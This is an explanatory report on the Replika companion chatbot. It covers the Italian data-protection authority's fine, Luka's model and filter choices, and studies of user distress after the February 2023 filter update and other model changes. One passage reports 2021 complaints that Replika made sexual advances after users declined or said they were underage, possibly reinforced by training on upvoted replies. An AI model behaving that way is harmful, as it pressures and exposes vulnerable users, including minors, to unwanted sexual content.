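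Luka's descriptions of its safety system also differ slightly. In its letter to the Garante, it said that filters for subjects such as self-harm prompted the LLM to respond appropriately, for example by changing the topic. In the blog post, it said that it avoided generated text altogether when the subject was self-harm. Luka may have used "LLM" in the letter to mean the whole chatbot.

The authority found three main failings as of 2 February 2023. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of personal data, including the development of its language model. Its privacy policy was incomplete and misleading, and it had no system for verifying users' ages. Luka later said it relied on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for developing the model. To use this basis, a company must show that it has a lawful purpose, that it needs the data, and that people's rights don't outweigh its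 interest. Luka submitted an undated assessment that contained none of these arguments.

The Garante's *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025, gives the fine as 5 million euros, an amount the published decision leaves out. The fine did not settle whether Luka had trained its models lawfully, which the authority left to a separate inquiry announced in the same press release. The authority asked Luka what kinds of personal data the company had used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised the data or replaced identifiers with codes. Notes on the authority's web pages describe an appeal against the decision as pending, and the pages give no outcome for the new inquiry.

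### What Luka has disclosed since 2024

Kuyda's early 2024 interview is the most technically detailed of the later statements. By then Replika chose a model for each message. A small, heavily fine-tuned model could handle small talk, while a message in a rare language went to a more capable one. A question about current events triggered a web search. In the background, other language models extracted memories, summarised conversations and detected emotions so that the avatar could show a fitting animation. Kuyda gave cost as a main reason for matching the model to the message, and called it overkill to use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to say "hey, how are you".

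Luka may also have given up its plan to pretrain its own models. In February 2023, Kuyda called the company's stream of user feedback "a great data flywheel", meaning that more users would produce more data and therefore better models. A year later she said the flywheel idea no longer made sense, because any new chatbot could quickly collect enough data and quality mattered more than quantity. She added that the AI industry had stopped talking about companies pretraining their own models, but she didn't say outright what had happened to Luka's plan.

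According to TBPN Digest's summary of a later interview with Kuyda, *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), closed models proved unusable for Replika because they had been trained too much on human feedback, and open models such as Meta's Llama solved the problem. This agrees with Kuyda's complaint in 2024 that the best new models all had the same overly polite assistant's voice. A company can change a model's manner more freely when it can download and retrain the model itself.

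In August, TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025) reported that Replika still ran a small transformer from 2020 for users who refused to migrate. This could be one of the in-house GPT-2 models, since Luka began moving to them around the end of 2020. But these are short summaries without transcripts, and the August one calls Kuyda Replika's chief executive, although she had stepped down early in 2025, according to MindSite News' *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026). Dmytro Klochko has led Replika since 2025, with Kuyda as an adviser.

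Luka has published very little about its models under Klochko. Klochko (2026), in *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*, announced "the biggest update we've ever shipped" and described a companion that follows up on earlier conversations and encourages users to contact people they know. Kuyda had explained in 2024 why following up is difficult. A system can find a stored memory when the user asks about it, because the question resembles the memory. But if the user hasn't mentioned their new dog today, the system has no question to match and must work out that this is a good moment to ask about the dog.

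Klochko didn't explain how the update handles this, or name a model, a size or a supplier. The company says on Replika's *Press & Research* page that it "rebuilt Replika from the ground up", which could refer to the app, its memory, its language models or all of them.

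## What users experienced and what outside studies can show

Luka rarely told users which model generated their companion's replies, so users noticed changes through the companion's behaviour. The best-documented upheaval, in February 2023, was officially a change of filters.

Replika may have begun filtering conversations in January 2023. *replika your money or your wife* (2023), a blog post from that March, describes features "quietly breaking" as the filtering began. On 2 February the Garante issued its order about Italian users' data. Within days, users in other countries also found that their Replikas no longer responded to erotic role-play (sexual conversation in character). According to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, the filters shut down sexual conversations even for people with long romantic histories with their chatbots. The change set off mental health crises for some of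 them. TheGamer reported that Replika's Reddit forum had a pinned post listing suicide hotlines.

On 12 February Kuyda wrote that "these filters are here to stay". In March she announced that anyone with an account from before 1 February 2023 could return to the earlier version of the app, including erotic role-play. She acknowledged users' reports that their Replika's "personality was gone" after the update. Newer users could not switch back, and Kuyda said Luka would develop a separate app for romance. Wikipedia dates the restoration to May, but Motherboard and Reuters both reported it in March.

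Kuyda maintained that nobody had pressured the company. The Decoder reported that she also said the filters were unrelated to the Italian order and that Luka had planned them long before it. The timing is a reason to doubt this, since the Garante had just criticised Replika for exposing minors to sexual content. Still, the reports of filtering in January fit her account, as does the cut-off date for the old version, which falls a day before the order. Even if work on the filters had begun earlier, the order could have led Luka to release them sooner or make them stricter.

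Luka also had other outside rules to follow. *I tell him everything that I do* (Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues) quotes a company post that attributed Replika's ban on nudity partly to scrutiny from Apple's and Google's app stores. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists external regulatory or legal pressure as the reason for the February change, but its reasons come from company announcements and news coverage, so this doesn't refute Kuyda.

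Motherboard reports that in 2021 some users complained that their Replikas made sexual advances after the users had said no or had said they were underage. Luka later tried to filter out this behaviour. Its training on upvoted replies may have contributed to the problem. If people who enjoyed flirting upvoted it often, the training would have made flirting more common for everyone else. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

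### How a filter can feel like a new model

Some users thought Luka had replaced the model, and Analytics India Magazine quotes one who called the update a "brain-switch". Their guess was reasonable, since larger models were due within weeks and some new users already had the GPT-3 option. Users whose companions turned cold on 10 February couldn't tell whether a new model was writing the replies or a new filter was blocking them.

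A filter alone could have made Replika's replies colder, without any change to the generative model. If the model writes ten candidate replies and the ranking model usually ranks the three affectionate ones highest, a stricter classifier that removes those three leaves the user with the best of the other seven, which may be polite and dull. That reply then becomes part of the context for the next message. Because language models tend to continue a conversation in the same tone, one blocked reply can make the next few colder too. According to The Decoder, users said the filter also reacted to relationship talk that wasn't erotic. If so, this would happen often.

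TheGamer reported on a parent who had got the app for a non-verbal autistic daughter and kept its filters on. The daughter noticed the change anyway, and missed her friend so much that the parent took the app away. Another filter against erotic content should have changed little for her, so either Luka had changed the model or the new classifier was blocking ordinary affection.

Luka's records could separate the effect of the filter from that of the model, if they show which filter and which model each user had on each day. Comparing users who had the same model but different filters would isolate the filter's effect, and the reverse comparison would isolate the model's. Outsiders could partly separate the two using saved chats. A romance filter should have little effect on a conversation about cooking, whereas a new model would change the wording there too. Since the new models gave longer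 answers, it would be useful to compare the length of replies on neutral subjects before and after the start of February.

A little evidence of this kind came later. Some users in Henriksen and colleagues' study found Replika less restricted on the web than in the phone app. If the same model served both, the difference came from the filters. The March reversal is less informative because Luka offered the earlier version as a whole, so users who were relieved to have their companion back may have been responding to the old filters, an old model or both.

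### The Harvard studies of the February update

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues treated the restriction as a natural experiment, in which researchers compare people before and after an event they didn't arrange. Their first paper was *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI: Identity Discontinuity in Human-AI Relationships*. A review article, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, summarises two of their studies of the update. In one, the daily share of negative posts on Reddit rose after the update and stayed higher for close to a month. In the other, users surveyed soon after the update reported more mourning and worse mental health if they felt that their chatbot's identity had changed.

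The survey links users' sense that their companion had changed identity to their distress, but it can't show which came first. Someone already miserable about losing erotic role-play may be more likely to say that the companion is no longer the same.

De Freitas and colleagues returned to the subject in *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), which also covers OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles reports the study's main numbers in *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the two changes. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

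These are shares of posts, so they can change even if the people already posting don't. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative. If its regulars post as before and 403 complaints arrive from people who had never posted, the negative share becomes 533 out of 1,403, or 38%. Those complaints would be real and would matter, but the rise from 13% to 38% doesn't mean that a quarter of Replika's users, or even of its forum's regulars, went from content to unhappy.

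Boles connects the larger rise for Replika to the app's focus on intimate relationships. Another explanation is that Replika's users got the filters without warning, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that a conversation with an AI would end than when it stopped suddenly.

Boles describes both events as major model updates. Do and colleagues sorted 30 such changes on 19 platforms by type. They put Replika's in a category of its own, "feature removal", separate from the four cases in which a company changed the model behind a companion. Their classification fits Luka's announcements better. The ChatGPT half of the Harvard results is therefore better evidence of how people react to a new model, while the Replika half is evidence of how they react to losing a valued kind of conversation.

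### Later complaints, and who makes them

Henriksen and colleagues, at two Danish universities and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, looked at a longer period. In May 2024 they collected 1,993 posts from the Replika forum. About half were new posts from 2024, and the rest were the top posts of 2023. They read 111 of these posts and 4,401 comments, labelling each passage by subject, and stopped when new posts produced no new labels.

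Users repeatedly wrote that after updates their Replika had forgotten their name, misgendered them, turned hostile or announced a break-up. They called this "Post Update Blues", and some called themselves Luka's "test bunnies". Some recreated their companion in rival apps such as Nomi, Chai and Kindroid. One user tried several of these and concluded that only a model running on one's own computer could be trusted.

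The researchers also found few explicit discussions of privacy. People told their Replika about their health, sexual preferences and daily events because that was how the relationship grew. Those who worried about privacy feared that Luka would sell their conversations or that someone would use them for blackmail. Some had begun to hold back in sexual role-play in case the rules changed.

A study like this can show that an experience exists and describe it well, but it can't show how common it is. Top posts are the ones other members found most interesting, which favours dramatic stories. The check on whether the two readers labelled posts alike used only two posts at a time. The quotations are reworded to protect their writers, so their exact phrasing can't support conclusions.

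Forum members are also a small share of Replika's users. In 2024, the Replika forum had about 80,000 members and the app had more than 30 million registered users, or roughly one member for every 375 accounts. Many accounts are surely inactive, and most forum members never post. De Freitas told Boles that people on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users and that he expected the average person to react less strongly. If Luka was still asking users how each conversation had made them feel, comparing the answers from January and March 2023 would include people who don't use Reddit.

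More recent research covers more companions but relies heavily on the same kind of evidence. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) used software to group posts from a forum about AI partners and found six main themes, one of which was coping with model updates and loss. Rocha, a researcher whose work appears in the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, went through several years of posts on the Replika forum and found users advising each other on how to guide a companion through a system update. Do and colleagues report that *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that reactions depend on what users think caused the change, whether they believe it is final, and how much they feel they can do about it. The confusion between filters and models therefore has some practical importance, because a user who blames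 a filter can hope that Luka will lift it, as it did in March 2023, while one who believes the old model is gone has more reason to grieve.

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, searched four databases for studies of people whose AI companion had changed or disappeared. They kept 14 studies from 1,450 records and concluded only that such losses "may be linked" to effects resembling a break-up or grief that other people don't recognise.

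### Do bigger upgrades cause bigger revolts?

Kuyda said in 2025 that Replika's largest jumps between models had caused the largest revolts, even when the new model was better. Her earlier account of how existing users resisted Luka's first much larger model supports this. A similar protest followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5, which the company presented as progress. Thousands of users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o until OpenAI brought back the previous model, GPT-4o, as an option. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 of these posts and found that about 27% showed emotional attachment to the old model, according to The Decoder. Lai concluded that forcing users to switch, with no choice of model, was a key cause of the protest.

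However, Replika's best-known user revolt came after Luka added a filter, probably on top of the same small GPT-2 that users had been happy with in January. Users can therefore revolt without a large jump in the model. A proper test of Kuyda's rule would require a list of all Luka's upgrades, including the ones nobody minded, with the size of each jump and the number of complaints.

The research by Do and colleagues can't supply this, although it is the largest of its kind. They had Reddit data for 19 of their 30 events, some 7.1 million posts and comments. From the 90 days before each event, they estimated how much anxiety, loneliness or grief forum users would have expressed if nothing had happened, and compared that with the two weeks afterwards. To allow for outside news, they used three forums that the events didn't affect, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of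 anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose at once. For several outcomes, the rises were larger when the company had removed something that users relied on to keep up the relationship, or had given them little help with the transition. But unless users lost access altogether, an event was included only if someone had documented a negative reaction, so an upgrade that pleased everybody would be missing.

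A "better" model can cause a revolt because Luka mostly used the word to mean a higher share of upvotes on individual replies. A model can gain upvotes while losing the jokes, pet names and habits of speech that make a companion recognisable. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes that users give some of these features far more weight than others when they judge whether an AI is still the same one. The theory concerns robots and other AI with bodies, and Ru presents its central mechanism as untested. It would explain why the number of improvements matters less than which familiar features disappear.

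It also points to a weakness in Luka's testing. The company tried out its GPT-3 option on new users, who are convenient for an A/B test because they have no habits that could distort the comparison. But for the same reason they can't miss the old companion, so a model could do better in every test on newcomers and still upset people who had been talking to Replika for three years.

Luka eventually let users keep older versions, first through the March 2023 option and later through the legacy model. One of Henriksen and colleagues' reworded quotations advises changing a setting to match "the December 2022 update", which suggests that users could at some point choose versions by date. These options helped attached users, but they complicate research. Two people who wrote about "Replika" on the same day in 2024 may have been talking to models of very different sizes, and those using the old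 one had chosen it because they disliked the new one.

### When researchers name the wrong model

Outsiders have often been wrong about which model Replika used. Henriksen and colleagues write that it was "initially built on GPT-3", although the app opened to the public three years before GPT-3 came out. They add that Luka optimised GPT-3 to handle more users. This seems to be a garbled account of the engineers' work on GPT-2, since OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own machines. The Decoder updated its article on the February filters to say that Replika now used GPT-2.

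The mistake matters little in the Henriksen study, because the findings concern what users wrote about their companions and would be the same whatever the model. It matters more in a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, which Maples and colleagues (2024) conducted in late 2021 and published as a study of "GPT3-enabled chatbots". Luka had finished its switch to GPT-2 by that December, so most of the students were probably talking to GPT-2 at the time. Some would have been recalling months when GPT-3 was still in use, but even in 2020 it had supplied only about one reply in five.

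In the survey, 3% of the students, about 30 people, said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Luka's later safety system answered messages about self-harm with scripts and stored replies. If Replika also did this in 2021, sentences that people wrote in advance may have helped some of those students. Because the paper's title makes the result look like evidence about GPT-3, a developer could take the study as a recommendation for the language model and build a chatbot without the scripts.
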